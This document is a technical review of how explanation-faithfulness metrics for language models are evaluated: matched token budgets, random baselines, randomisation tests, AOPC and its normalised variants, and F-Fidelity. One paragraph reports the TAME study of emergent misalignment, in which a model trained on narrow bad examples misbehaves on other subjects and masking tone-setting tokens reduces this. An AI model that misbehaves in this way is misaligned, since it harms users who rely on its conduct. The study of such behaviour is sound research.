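Sun and colleagues average the scores over several sizes up to the full budget, but they describe those sizes in two incompatible ways. In the main equations, θ depends on k. For the guitar example, k = 1, 2 and 3 give budgets of 4, 5 and 8 tokens, and all three types have to match each of them (apart from the pairs' difficulty with five). The appendix describes a different procedure. The researchers first calculate the full budget, then mask one more item at a time until they reach it. The sizes along the way then depend on the type:

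| Type | Tokens masked at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 |
| Token pairs | 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8 | 4.5 |
| Span pairs | 4, 5, 8 | 5.7 |

All three types end at eight masked tokens, but the average step masks more tokens for span pairs than for single tokens or token pairs. The final score is an average over the steps, so matching the endpoint alone doesn't make the comparison equal.

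Two consecutive steps for the token pairs mask the same four tokens, because guitar/floor adds no new token. Counting both steps gives that set of tokens twice the weight of any other. The evaluation code in ferret, a software toolkit for testing explanations, skips any step that would remove the same tokens as the step before. Doing the same here would raise the average for token pairs from 4.5 to 4.6.

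If the items don't overlap and each has g tokens, the steps mask g, 2g, 3g and so on up to θ tokens, for an average of (θ + g) / 2. With a budget of 12 tokens, single tokens average 6.5, token pairs average 7, and four-token span pairs average 8. Span pairs average (g − 1) / 2 more masked tokens than single tokens whatever the budget, so the difference matters more when the budget is small.

This could affect the scores. For example, if a model changes its label whenever seven or more tokens are missing, regardless of which ones, every 12-token explanation should get the same comprehensiveness score. But the label changes at six of the 12 steps for single tokens, which gives 0.50, and at two of the three steps for span pairs, which gives 0.67.

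The same happens with sufficiency. If the model returns to its original label as soon as its input contains any seven tokens, the label differs from the original at half of the single-token steps but only a third of the span-pair steps. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so span pairs again score better than single tokens.

If the researchers followed the appendix, span pairs had an advantage on both measures. Their poor comprehensiveness results would then be more convincing, because they won no cases even with that advantage. On sufficiency, the larger steps could have decided some close cases, so the seven wins for span pairs would be less convincing.

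Scoring all three types at θ(x, 1), θ(x, 2) and θ(x, 3), as in the main equations, would remove the problem without requiring new explanations. Scoring only at the full budget would also be fair, but would ignore how well each method ordered its items within that budget.

### Letting span pairs set the budget

Letting the largest explanation type set the token budget is practical. Researchers can lengthen a ranked list of tokens one token at a time, but they can't shorten a span without deciding which words to drop, and the shortened span may no longer be a coherent phrase.

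The drawback is that the test doesn't measure how single tokens perform at the lengths people would normally use. If "guitar" and "banjo" are the main reason for the contradiction, a token method could stop after two words, but with a budget of eight it has to add six more. The extra words don't usually lower its faithfulness scores, though the test doesn't reward the method for finding a short explanation. Token pairs have the same problem.

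The budget also depends on the algorithm that builds the spans. If another algorithm merged more neighbouring words, θ would rise for every type, even with the same model and prediction. The threshold varies between inputs only with the length of their spans, and longer spans don't necessarily mean that the model used more of the text. The faithfulness figures use only k = 3, so they don't show whether single tokens would still lead on comprehensiveness with the smaller budget from one span pair or the larger budget from six.

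### What a token count leaves out

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they flatten each pair into its separate tokens to count distinct tokens. One explanation might pair the instruments (guitar/banjo) and the places (stage/floor), while another mixes them (guitar/floor and stage/banjo). Masking all four words produces the same input for both, so they get the same faithfulness score at that size, as does a list of the four single tokens. The test therefore compares which tokens each explanation type selects, but it doesn't measure whether the model combines the tokens that a pair method links.

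Testing a link requires masking its two sides separately as well as together. In the earlier review "not good", "not" alone raised the probability of "negative" by 0.10 and "good" alone lowered it by 0.40. If the two effects were independent, both words together would have lowered it by 0.30. They raised it by 0.40, so the combination accounts for the difference of 0.70. Flattening discards this information, the main reason for using pairs. Sun and colleagues compare the links themselves with human annotations, but to measure agreement rather than faithfulness.

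Explanations with the same number of tokens can also differ greatly in the number of items. Eight tokens, four from each text, could come from four separate pairs or from all 16 possible pairs between them. Both sets have the same θ, but a reader would find the 16 pairs much harder to follow. When people will read the explanations, Sun and colleagues suggest showing them the highlighted tokens and links and asking which version they prefer.

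### The missing unmatched comparison

The study doesn't include a run without matching, so it can't show how much the dynamic threshold changed the ranking. Such a run would compare the top three single tokens, the top three token pairs and the top three span pairs at their natural sizes, using the same models, inputs and placeholder. Span pairs would probably do better on comprehensiveness than they did in the matched test, because they would mask several times as many tokens as the single-token method.

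The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, submitted July 2026) reprints the study without changing its scientific content. It corrects the labels on the faithfulness figures but keeps the contradictory sufficiency equation and still includes no unmatched run.

Such a run would need fairly little computation, because most of the work is in computing the explanations, which the researchers have already done. If span pairs won most cases on comprehensiveness at their natural sizes, matching would have reversed the ranking, since they won none at equal size. If three single tokens still beat three much longer span pairs, the advantage of single tokens would be strong enough to outweigh a large difference in size.

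## Random explanations of the same size

Giving every method the same number of tokens shows which one scored highest, but not whether any of them scored well. Three methods that each return eight tokens could all have found the words the model relied on, or all have done no better than random selection. A matched random baseline, which is a randomly chosen set of items of the same size as the explanation and scored in the same way, helps to tell these cases apart.

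### What a raw score leaves out

DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens at random in every ERASER dataset, not only e-SNLI, and averaged ten runs. The results for two datasets are below.

| Ranking | FEVER comprehensiveness (higher is better) | FEVER sufficiency (lower is better) | e-SNLI comprehensiveness | e-SNLI sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
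| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.07 would be twice the random score on FEVER but below the random score on e-SNLI, so it can only be interpreted alongside the random score for the same dataset. On FEVER, attention beat random order by only 0.003 on comprehensiveness and tied with it on sufficiency, while LIME's comprehensiveness was about six times the random score. Without the random scores in the first row, attention would look like the weakest of three working methods, when it is actually hard to tell apart from guessing. DeYoung and colleagues give no spread for the ten runs, so the gap of 0.003 could be noise. Attention did much better on film reviews, with a sufficiency of 0.097 against 0.330 for random order.

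High raw scores can mislead too. *ICE*, a testing framework by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), includes 120 comparisons in which the items are sentences from a model's written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty set a pass mark of 0.5 for the raw score and 55 per cent for the win rate, the share of random explanations that the tested one beats. The two measures gave different results in 53 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the raw score passed. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19 per cent, so removing random sentences usually had a larger effect. ERASER sets no pass mark, so Basu and Chakraborty chose 0.5 themselves, and the number of disagreements depends partly on that choice.

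### The test step by step

The version for tokens tests one explanation at a time. Write s(x) for the model's score for its original prediction on the full text, and s(∅) for the same score on an empty text. The empty text is there because a model may favour one label before it has read anything. Write s(r) for the score when the explanation's tokens, r, stay in place and an operator deletes or replaces all the others. The test has six steps:

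1. Calculate the explanation's normalised score retention, NSR(r) = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)). A value of 1 means that the tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text.
2. Draw M random sets of tokens from the same text, each with as many tokens as r.
3. Apply the same operator to each random set and calculate its NSR.
4. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the explanation.
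5. Calculate the effect size, d = (NSR(r) − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random sets' NSR.
6. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + b) / (M + 1), where b is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the explanation.

If there are several operators, the algorithm averages each set's NSR over them before comparing. Most of the published results use one operator at a time.

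In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these two words the probability is 0.72, and with an empty text it is 0.50, so NSR = 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 per cent.

Dividing by s(x) − s(∅) makes retention comparable between texts, but it doesn't usually affect the win rate, the effect size or the p-value, because every set from one text has the same divisor. The exceptions are texts on which the model is less confident than on an empty text, and these need separate treatment. Suppose the probability is 0.60 for the full text and 0.70 for the empty one. A set that yields 0.58 then has an NSR of 1.2, and a set that yields 0.66 has an NSR of 0.4, so the set with the lower probability wins.

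### How much 50 draws can show

An explanation that beats all 50 random sets has b = 0 and a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. This is the lowest p-value possible with 50 sets, however faithful the explanation is. In the film review, four random sets did at least as well as the explanation, so p = 5/51, or about 0.098. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the explanation's win rate was 92 per cent.

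The limit matters more when researchers test many texts at once. Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 10 per cent. The correction sorts the p-values of N texts from lowest to highest and finds the last position i where the p-value is at most 0.10 × i / N. Everything up to that position counts as significant. With 500 texts and a lowest possible p-value of 1/51, the condition can't hold before position 99, so either at least 99 explanations count as significant or none do.

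This probably explains an odd pattern in the BERT results, which used 100 draws. With 500 texts, the smallest nonzero number of significant explanations is 50, or 10 per cent. Of 20 combinations of method and dataset, 17 had no significant explanations, and the other three had 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 per cent. If the correction was applied to each combination separately, the zeros don't mean that every explanation was at chance. A single explanation out of 500 would need a p-value of 0.0002 to pass, which takes 4,999 draws.

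Very short texts cause a different problem, because the random draws often pick the explanation itself. The film review has five words, which form only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 draws will be the explanation. The algorithm counts these ties as failures to win, so even the best possible pair would have an expected win rate of only 90 per cent.

Ties also lower the win rate that chance alone produces. If the explanation is one word out of five, it ties with a fifth of the draws, and a randomly chosen word wins only 40 per cent of the time on average. Counting each tie as half a win would restore the rate to 50 per cent. For very short texts, scoring every possible set once is simpler, and for the film review it takes ten runs of the model instead of 50. The problem shrinks quickly as texts get longer, since there are 5,985 ways to choose four tokens out of 21.

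### Explanations that did worse than random

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: SST-2 (SST with two labels), IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. They explained up to 500 texts per dataset with attention and with gradients, kept the top 20 per cent of tokens, and drew 50 random sets for each explanation. This gave 56 combinations of model, task and method.

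With deletion as the operator, 18 of the 56 had an average win rate below 50 per cent. Of these, 14 used gradients and four used attention. In some short reviews, the gradient method gave its highest score to the word "a" and ignored the adjectives, and its explanations didn't beat any of the random sets.

If all 56 configurations were exactly at chance, sampling error would put about half of them below 50 per cent, so how far the 18 win rates fall below 50 is more informative than their number. The confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for a few win rates extend up to 5.5 points on either side. Nine of the 18 fall short of 50 by more than that, and the other nine could be at chance. Only two are below 40 per cent: gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5, and gradients for DeepSeek on AG News, at 39.1. Six of the 18 come from SST-2, where ties in the shortest texts may have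 lowered the win rate slightly. Some explanations therefore seem to be worse than random, but probably in fewer than a third of the configurations, and another operator or budget can change the result.

### Matching each text or the dataset average

Random baselines of matched size existed before *ICE*. Sun and colleagues matched theirs to the average explanation size across the dataset. ERASER matched sizes text by text, because DeYoung and colleagues cut every ranking at the same percentages of the same text. Basu and Chakraborty write that no earlier framework, including the one by Sun and colleagues, provides randomisation testing against baselines of equal size, but only the statistical test is new. It compares each explanation with a distribution of random ones.

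Matching the average can give the wrong answer when texts differ in length. Suppose that masking 10 per cent of a text lowers the probability of the prediction by 0.10, whichever words are masked. A fair test should then find that every explanation performs at chance.

| Text | Tokens | Tokens in explanation | Fall in probability | Random tokens (average size) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
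| Short | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Long | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Average | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.36 |

The explanations look much worse than random, averaging 0.20 against 0.36, because six random tokens make up most of the short text. With two random tokens for the short text and ten for the long one, both averages would be 0.20.

The error can also favour the explanations. Suppose two texts have 20 tokens each, their explanations have two and ten tokens, and the model changes its label whenever eight or more tokens are missing. Removing the explanations changes the label on one of the two texts. Removing six random tokens, the average explanation size, never changes it. The explanations therefore look better than random, even though the choice of words again makes no difference.

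A size based on a dataset average can exceed the length of a text. *Learning to Explain* (2026) selects 15 tokens on CoLA, a set of sentences that people judged for grammar, because annotators marked 15 on average. If a sentence has fewer than 15 tokens, the procedure selects all of them. A random explanation of the same size would be identical, so the sentence can't show whether a method does better than chance.

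Sun and colleagues' comparisons with random selections are therefore uncertain where the margins are small, as they may be for the sufficiency of pairs and spans on FEVER. This would be easy to fix, because they had already calculated the number of explanation tokens for each text.

### Random tokens or random spans

A random explanation can match the shape of the tested one as well as its size. According to the captions to their faithfulness results, Sun and colleagues compare single tokens with a baseline of random tokens, token pairs with random token pairs, and span pairs with random span pairs.

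A span method should be compared with random spans of the same length as well as with the same number of scattered random tokens. It could beat the scattered tokens on sufficiency merely because its phrases are coherent and the scattered tokens are not. If it also beats the random spans, it found a better place in the text than chance would.

A text has far fewer unbroken spans than scattered sets of the same size. In a text of 21 tokens, four tokens can form 5,985 sets but only 18 unbroken spans. Even if the explanation is the best of the 18, the chance of picking it at random is 1/18, or about 0.056, and drawing the same spans repeatedly adds no evidence. Pairs of spans allow more combinations. For example, a three-token span in a 12-token premise has ten possible positions and a two-token span in a nine-token hypothesis has eight, which makes 80 pairs.

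### One draw or many

Judging a single explanation requires comparing it with many random draws. Fewer may be enough to judge a method's average performance, because the noise each draw adds largely cancels out over hundreds of texts.

Suppose the true gap between an explanation and random choice varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the score of a random set varies by the same amount between draws. With 500 texts and one random draw per text, the standard error of the average gap is √((0.04 + 0.04) / 500), or 0.013. With 50 draws per text, it is √((0.04 + 0.0008) / 500), or 0.009. Drawing 50 times as many random sets reduces the error by less than a third, so adding texts would usually be a better use of the computing time.

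*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses this kind of pooled test. For each of 30 sales series, it measures the gap between the curve for masking the most important inputs first and the curve for masking inputs in random order. A t-test then checks whether the average gap differs from zero. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that three draws per image were enough in a check on image models, with a standard deviation between repetitions of less than 0.0015.

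A pooled test can't identify which explanations failed. An average win rate of 60 per cent could mean that every explanation beats 60 per cent of its random sets, or that a fifth of the explanations beat all of theirs while the rest are at chance. Anyone relying on individual explanations needs the distribution for each text.

### When random choice beats designed methods

Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues (2027), in *Worse than Random*, found that random selection is surprisingly hard to beat in unsupervised feature selection, where a method picks the most useful columns of a dataset without seeing the labels. They compared eight methods with random selections of the same size on 23 datasets, using five kinds of classifier and a clustering algorithm to judge the selected columns. They repeated the random selection 100 times.

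None of the eight methods was significantly better than random selection overall, for any classifier or for clustering. Rajabinasab and colleagues also measured how far each result was from the average random run. The designed method was more than two standard deviations below that average in 34 per cent of cases and more than two above it in 21 per cent. Random selection would put only about 2 per cent of cases that far out in each direction, so the methods do differ from chance, but they are worse more often than they are better.

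Redundancy is a likely reason. On the image datasets, several methods probably chose neighbouring pixels with nearly the same information, while random selections covered the whole image. An explanation of a film review could fail in the same way. If its allotted words are "awful", "terrible" and "dreadful", the second and third may add little to the first.

Random selection also does well when almost any subset contains enough information. It did badly on madelon, an artificial dataset with a few useful columns among many noisy ones, where two of the designed methods clearly beat it. A small margin over random selection can therefore mean that the evidence is spread widely, not that the method is poor.

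The random runs varied more when the selections were small. With at most 10 per cent of the columns, the best and worst runs differed by up to about 0.2 in average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rajabinasab and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over many runs. Their numbers don't apply to faithfulness tests, because the researchers chose one set of columns for a whole dataset and trained new classifiers on it. But explanations are usually small selections too, so a single random draw is a poor baseline for judging any one of them.

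### What beating random does not establish

An explanation can beat random choice on one measure and lose to it on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In DeYoung and colleagues' results on e-SNLI, for example, attention did better than random order on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The NSR in *ICE* measures how well the explanation's tokens preserve the prediction, so a high win rate does not show that the explanation also beats random choice on comprehensiveness.

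Random tokens are also easy to beat in ordinary prose, because many of them are words such as "a" and "the". A rule that always selects adjectives would beat most random sets on the film review without using any information about the model. An explanation can beat them for the same reason, since sentiment words matter to almost every sentiment classifier. A stricter baseline would draw random words of the same kind as those in the explanation, or use an explanation of a different model's prediction on the same text.

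Matching the size doesn't control for rarity either. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on other subjects. Masking the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest attribution scores reduced the bad behaviour by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while a random mask of the same size did not reduce it. The highest scores went disproportionately to words that set the tone, but scores also tended to be higher for tokens that the original model found hard to predict. Among tokens of similar predictability, tone words still stood out in Llama, but in Qwen rarity explained most of the effect. The random mask could not have revealed this, because it matched only the number of tokens.

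Two methods can both beat random choice without being equally good. On FEVER, gradients and LIME both beat random order on comprehensiveness, but LIME scored more than three times as high as gradients. Win rates can hide such differences, because two methods that beat every random set both get 100 per cent, while the effect size still distinguishes them.

An explanation that fails to beat random choice may still be faithful. The model may hardly use the text, in which case there is little to find. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the model in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison had an F1 score of only 0.471. Random order scored 0.000 on comprehensiveness, and the three explanation methods scored between 0.010 and 0.028. The measure may also be at fault. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that compares faithfulness measures by how often they prefer faithful explanations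 to random ones. If a measure often fails that check, a win rate near 50 per cent may reflect a flaw in the measure rather than in the explanation.

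## Scoring over a range of sizes

A score at one budget is one point on a curve that plots the change in the prediction against the number of tokens removed, and a different budget could rank a different method first. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged that turning token scores into a selection of tokens forces researchers to pick one threshold. They therefore also averaged each method's score over several sizes, an idea they took from Samek and colleagues' work on images, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

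### Averaging over five sizes

ERASER uses five sizes, or bins: the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Write |B| for the number of bins and r_k for all the tokens up to and including bin k. The formula for comprehensiveness is:

AOPC = (1 / (|B| + 1)) × the sum, from k = 0 to |B|, of m(x) − m(x without r_k)

For comprehensiveness, the test removes nothing at k = 0, so the first term is zero and the formula divides the sum of five scores by six. If removing the words an explanation selects lowered the probability from 1 to 0 in all five bins, the explanation would score 0.83. For sufficiency, the term at k = 0 would compare the full text with an empty one, which adds the same amount to every method's total. Neither term changes the ranking of methods for one model. But a program that averages only the five bins will report comprehensiveness scores 20 per cent higher than the formula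 gives, so scores from different programs may not be comparable.

The bins also work differently on short texts. In a film review of 774 tokens, they contain about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. In an e-SNLI document of 16 tokens, 1 per cent is 0.16 tokens and 5 per cent is 0.8. A program that rounds up removes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, so the top token alone determines two of the five scores. A program that rounds down removes 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8, so two scores are always zero.

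### When two curves cross

Suppose two methods explain the same prediction on a text of 100 tokens. Method A puts the most influential single word first, but most of its later choices add little. Method B starts with weaker words and eventually removes a group that together matter a lot. The table shows how much the probability falls at each size.

| Tokens removed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
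| Method A | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Method B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

If the curves run straight between these points, they cross at about 15 per cent of the text. A single budget below that favours A and one above it favours B. An average has to weigh the two regions against each other, and the result depends on the bins and their weights:

| Way of averaging | Method A | Method B |
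|---|---|---|
| ERASER's formula with all five bins | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The same formula without the 1% bin | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Average height of the curve from 0 to 50% | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Dropping one bin changes the winner, and rounding down on a short text has the same effect as dropping it. The last row uses the same five measurements as the first but weights each stretch of the curve by its width. ERASER weights its bins equally even though they are unevenly spaced, so the three bins up to 10 per cent carry three fifths of the weight. In the last row, that region carries one fifth. Extra weight on small sizes makes sense if people will read short explanations, but researchers should choose the weights for that reason rather than accept a program's default bins.

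Some researchers use the name AOPC for an average over every possible size. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, remove one token at a time until none are left, which gives half the weight to explanations longer than half the text. They suspect that this dilutes the scores on long texts, where most removals have no effect. Suppose a prediction collapses once three particular words are gone. One method ranks them first, second and third, and another ranks them eighth, ninth and tenth. In a text of 20 tokens, the prediction has collapsed at 18 of the 20 steps for the first method and 11 for the second, for scores of 0.90 and 0.55. In a text of 100 tokens, the same rankings score 0.98 and 0.91, a much smaller difference.

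Averaging over sizes reduces the noise of single-size scores. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to explanations of image classifiers, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. They scored the explanations at 19 sizes, from 5 to 95 per cent of the image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, they used explanations from GradCAM, which highlights image regions. Ranking these by the area under the ordinary removal curve gave a correlation of 0.97 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, while rankings at single sizes averaged 0.42.

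On CIFAR-100, another set of small images, the same test with GradCAM ranked the noisier explanations higher. The correlation with the correct order was −0.81 for the area and averaged −0.57 for single sizes. Averaging therefore evened out errors that varied with size but couldn't correct an error that affected most sizes in the same way.

### Rescaling against an empty text

Averaging over sizes also leaves differences between models. A model that favours one label before reading anything will keep predicting it from almost any explanation. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the model's output for an empty text. Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.70 on an empty text, 0.75 on the explanation alone and 0.80 on the text without the explanation. Carton and colleagues define sufficiency so that higher is better,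 which makes its raw value 1 − (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.85. The rescaling has three steps:

1. Find the null difference, which is the fall from the full text to the empty one: 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.
2. Rescale sufficiency with the same ratio as the normalised score retention in *ICE*: (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.20 = 0.25.
3. Divide comprehensiveness by the null difference: (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.50.

Negative differences are treated as zero, and the final scores are limited to between 0 and 1. An explanation can have a raw sufficiency as high as 0.85 and still supply only a quarter of what the full text adds to the model's starting guess.

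Rescaling explained why near-empty highlights had high raw sufficiency in Wikipedia comments without a personal attack. The model predicted "no attack" by default, even without evidence. After rescaling, sufficiency for those comments was much lower. In FEVER, rescaling also evened out the comprehensiveness of explanations for supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the raw difference came from the model's bias. For film reviews, the difference between positive and negative labels remained.

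A weakness of this correction is that it divides by the null difference, which can be very small. If the model gives a probability of 0.90 to the full text and 0.89 to the empty one, a change of 0.005 moves the rescaled score by 0.5. Averages over many such texts could depend heavily on small fluctuations.

Rescaling doesn't equalise size either. An explanation that covers the whole text scores a perfect 1 on both measures, because keeping it preserves the full text and removing it leaves an empty one. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, found that the rescaled scores still rose with explanation length for all five methods they tested on four datasets, and for random scores too.

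The trend was weaker for comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference, a set of medical abstracts averaging 363 tokens. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the top 2 per cent, or about six tokens in 300, may already include all the words relevant to the task. They also give an example of repetition from an abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren. One method's selection repeated the drug's name and words such as "from" and "in". Its comprehensiveness was 0.813, against 0.853 for a more varied random selection.

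A large bin can raise an average score while making it harder to tell good explanations from bad. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each score preferred a method's explanation to a random one for the same input. On SST and AG News, this rate rose with length and then fell, because long random selections also contain enough information to support the prediction. On MultiRC, explanations covering 30 per cent of the text scored higher than those covering 20 per cent, but were harder to distinguish from random ones by score.

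Even averaged over ERASER's five bins, the rescaled scores were better for the method's explanation in only 39 per cent of comparisons for comprehensiveness and 35 per cent for sufficiency. Ties may explain part of this shortfall, since they count as failures and negative differences are set to zero. Zhao and Aletras's softer test, which Huang and Chan later corrected for size, needs no set length. It raised the rates to 53 and 46 per cent, still close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

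### Rescaling against the best and worst possible orders

A model's output on an empty text shows what it predicts by default, but not how many tokens it uses or how it combines them. Edin and colleagues show why this matters with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both models output 1 when all four features are present.

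Suppose an explanation method ranks the features perfectly for both models. Removing them one by one in that order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The second model gets a better score only because it relies on fewer features. Carton and colleagues' correction doesn't change either score, since both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the features are removed.

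Edin and colleagues therefore find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for a given model and input. Their normalised score is:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The lowest scores for the two models are 0.50 and 0.35, so the perfect ranking gets (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1 for the first and (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 1 for the second. The paper's equation subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which would give a perfect ranking a score of zero, but the accompanying algorithm has the correct version.

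Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because even twelve tokens have about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, and searching a 512-token text with BERT took about ten minutes. AG News required keeping 1,000, possibly because some words affect the prediction only when several of them are removed together.

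On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have more faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of methods within one model. On AG News, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC between models, and they argue that such studies may need re-evaluation.

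The correction is therefore usually unnecessary when comparing methods on one model. It also doesn't fix unequal sizes, because rescaling two averages with the same limits keeps any advantage span methods get from their larger steps.

### Fixing the effect and measuring the size

Researchers can also fix the change they want to see in the model's output and measure how many tokens it takes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with models that sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They ranked attention weights by size, by gradient, by the product of the two and at random. They then removed weights from the top of each ranking until the model changed its decision, and recorded the share removed. These weights applied to the model's internal representations of words or sentences, not the words themselves, so the results describe the last attention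 layer more directly than the input.

Removing inputs in order of attention usually took fewer removals to change the decision than removing them in random order, but often took more than following the gradient order. For every model whose representations drew on surrounding words or sentences, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

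Whichever ranking was used, the decision often changed late, sometimes only after nearly all the items had been removed. It changed sooner in models that mixed information only between neighbouring words, and sooner still in models that didn't mix it at all. The share of items removed before the decision changes therefore depends on the model as well as the ranking. Edin and colleagues suspect that this measure has the same problem as AOPC for comparing models, because a model that relies on few features will change its decision sooner.

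The two invented methods illustrate when comparing at a fixed size and comparing at a fixed effect give the same result. Suppose the model chooses between two labels and initially gives its chosen label a probability of 0.98. The label then changes once that probability has fallen by more than 0.48.

| Measurement | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing 5% of tokens | 0.36 | 0.14 | A |
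| Tokens needed for a fall of 0.30 | 3% | 10% | A |
| Fall after removing 50% of tokens | 0.52 | 0.80 | B |
| Tokens needed to change the label | 30% | 17% | B |

The curves cross at a size of about 15 per cent and a fall of about 0.44. The two designs agree if the chosen size and the chosen effect are both below the crossing or both above it. A budget of 5 per cent and a change of label are on opposite sides, so they favour different methods. If both curves rise steadily and never cross, the designs always agree. Real curves can also dip, because removing a word that counted against the prediction makes the model more confident, so a label that changes after ten removals may change back after twelve.

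Researchers who fix the effect don't need to choose a budget, but they still have to choose which effect to fix. A change of label is a natural choice for classification, but Serrano and Smith warn that it is too coarse for tasks such as translation, where almost any removal can alter the output. The test also gives no result for texts where the decision never changes, often because the model predicts the same label from an empty input, so Serrano and Smith left these texts out.

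Large items are a disadvantage here, though they can help in an average over steps. If five tokens are enough to change the label, a method that adds four-token spans will record eight tokens. Counting distinct tokens doesn't remove this overshoot.

A ranking also may not produce the smallest set that changes the decision. Serrano and Smith describe that set as the gold standard, but they couldn't search for it because the number of subsets grows exponentially with length. When another ranking changed the decision with fewer items, they could show that attention hadn't produced the smallest set.

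The smallest set that preserves a prediction can differ in size from the smallest set whose removal changes it. If a review contains "awful" and "dreadful" and either word is enough for a negative label, keeping one word preserves the label, but changing it requires removing both. If the label depends on the two words together, preserving it requires keeping both, but removing either one changes it. Anyone reporting the size needed must therefore state which of the two they measured.

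Human highlights are not ranked, but researchers can still plot a curve for them. Carton and colleagues removed the highlighting from random shares of the highlighted words, in steps of 5 per cent, and averaged several trials. For film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly. This suggests that the highlights were redundant, because the words still highlighted supported the prediction, and so did the few returned to the rest of the text. For e-SNLI and MultiRC the pattern was mostly the opposite, which suggests that the highlighted words supported the prediction only in combination.

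### Reading the size from the curve

If the important part of an input has a definite size, the curve might reveal it. Zheng and colleagues' *F-Fidelity* is designed so that its curve flattens near that size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole input.
2. Take the s highest-ranked elements as the explanation.
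3. Remove a random share α of those elements, but never more than β of the whole input.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy, averaged over repeated draws, and repeat for other values of s.

The limit in step 3 keeps the damage within the range the copy saw in training, and it also produces the plateau. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, a digit fills 200 of them, and the ranking puts every digit pixel ahead of the background. With α = 0.5, the average number of digit pixels removed is:

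| Pixels in the explanation (s) | β = 0.05 (at most 50 removed) | β = 0.15 (at most 150 removed) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 33 | 100 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 |

With β = 0.05, removals reach the limit when the explanation has 100 pixels. The number of digit pixels removed then stays at 50 until the explanation reaches 200 pixels, after which it falls because some removals fall on background pixels. With β = 0.15, this plateau runs from 200 to 300 pixels. The total number of removals still grows over that range, but all the extra ones fall on the background. The plateau always has one end at 200 pixels, the true size, and the other at β/α of the image, which moves when the researcher changes β.

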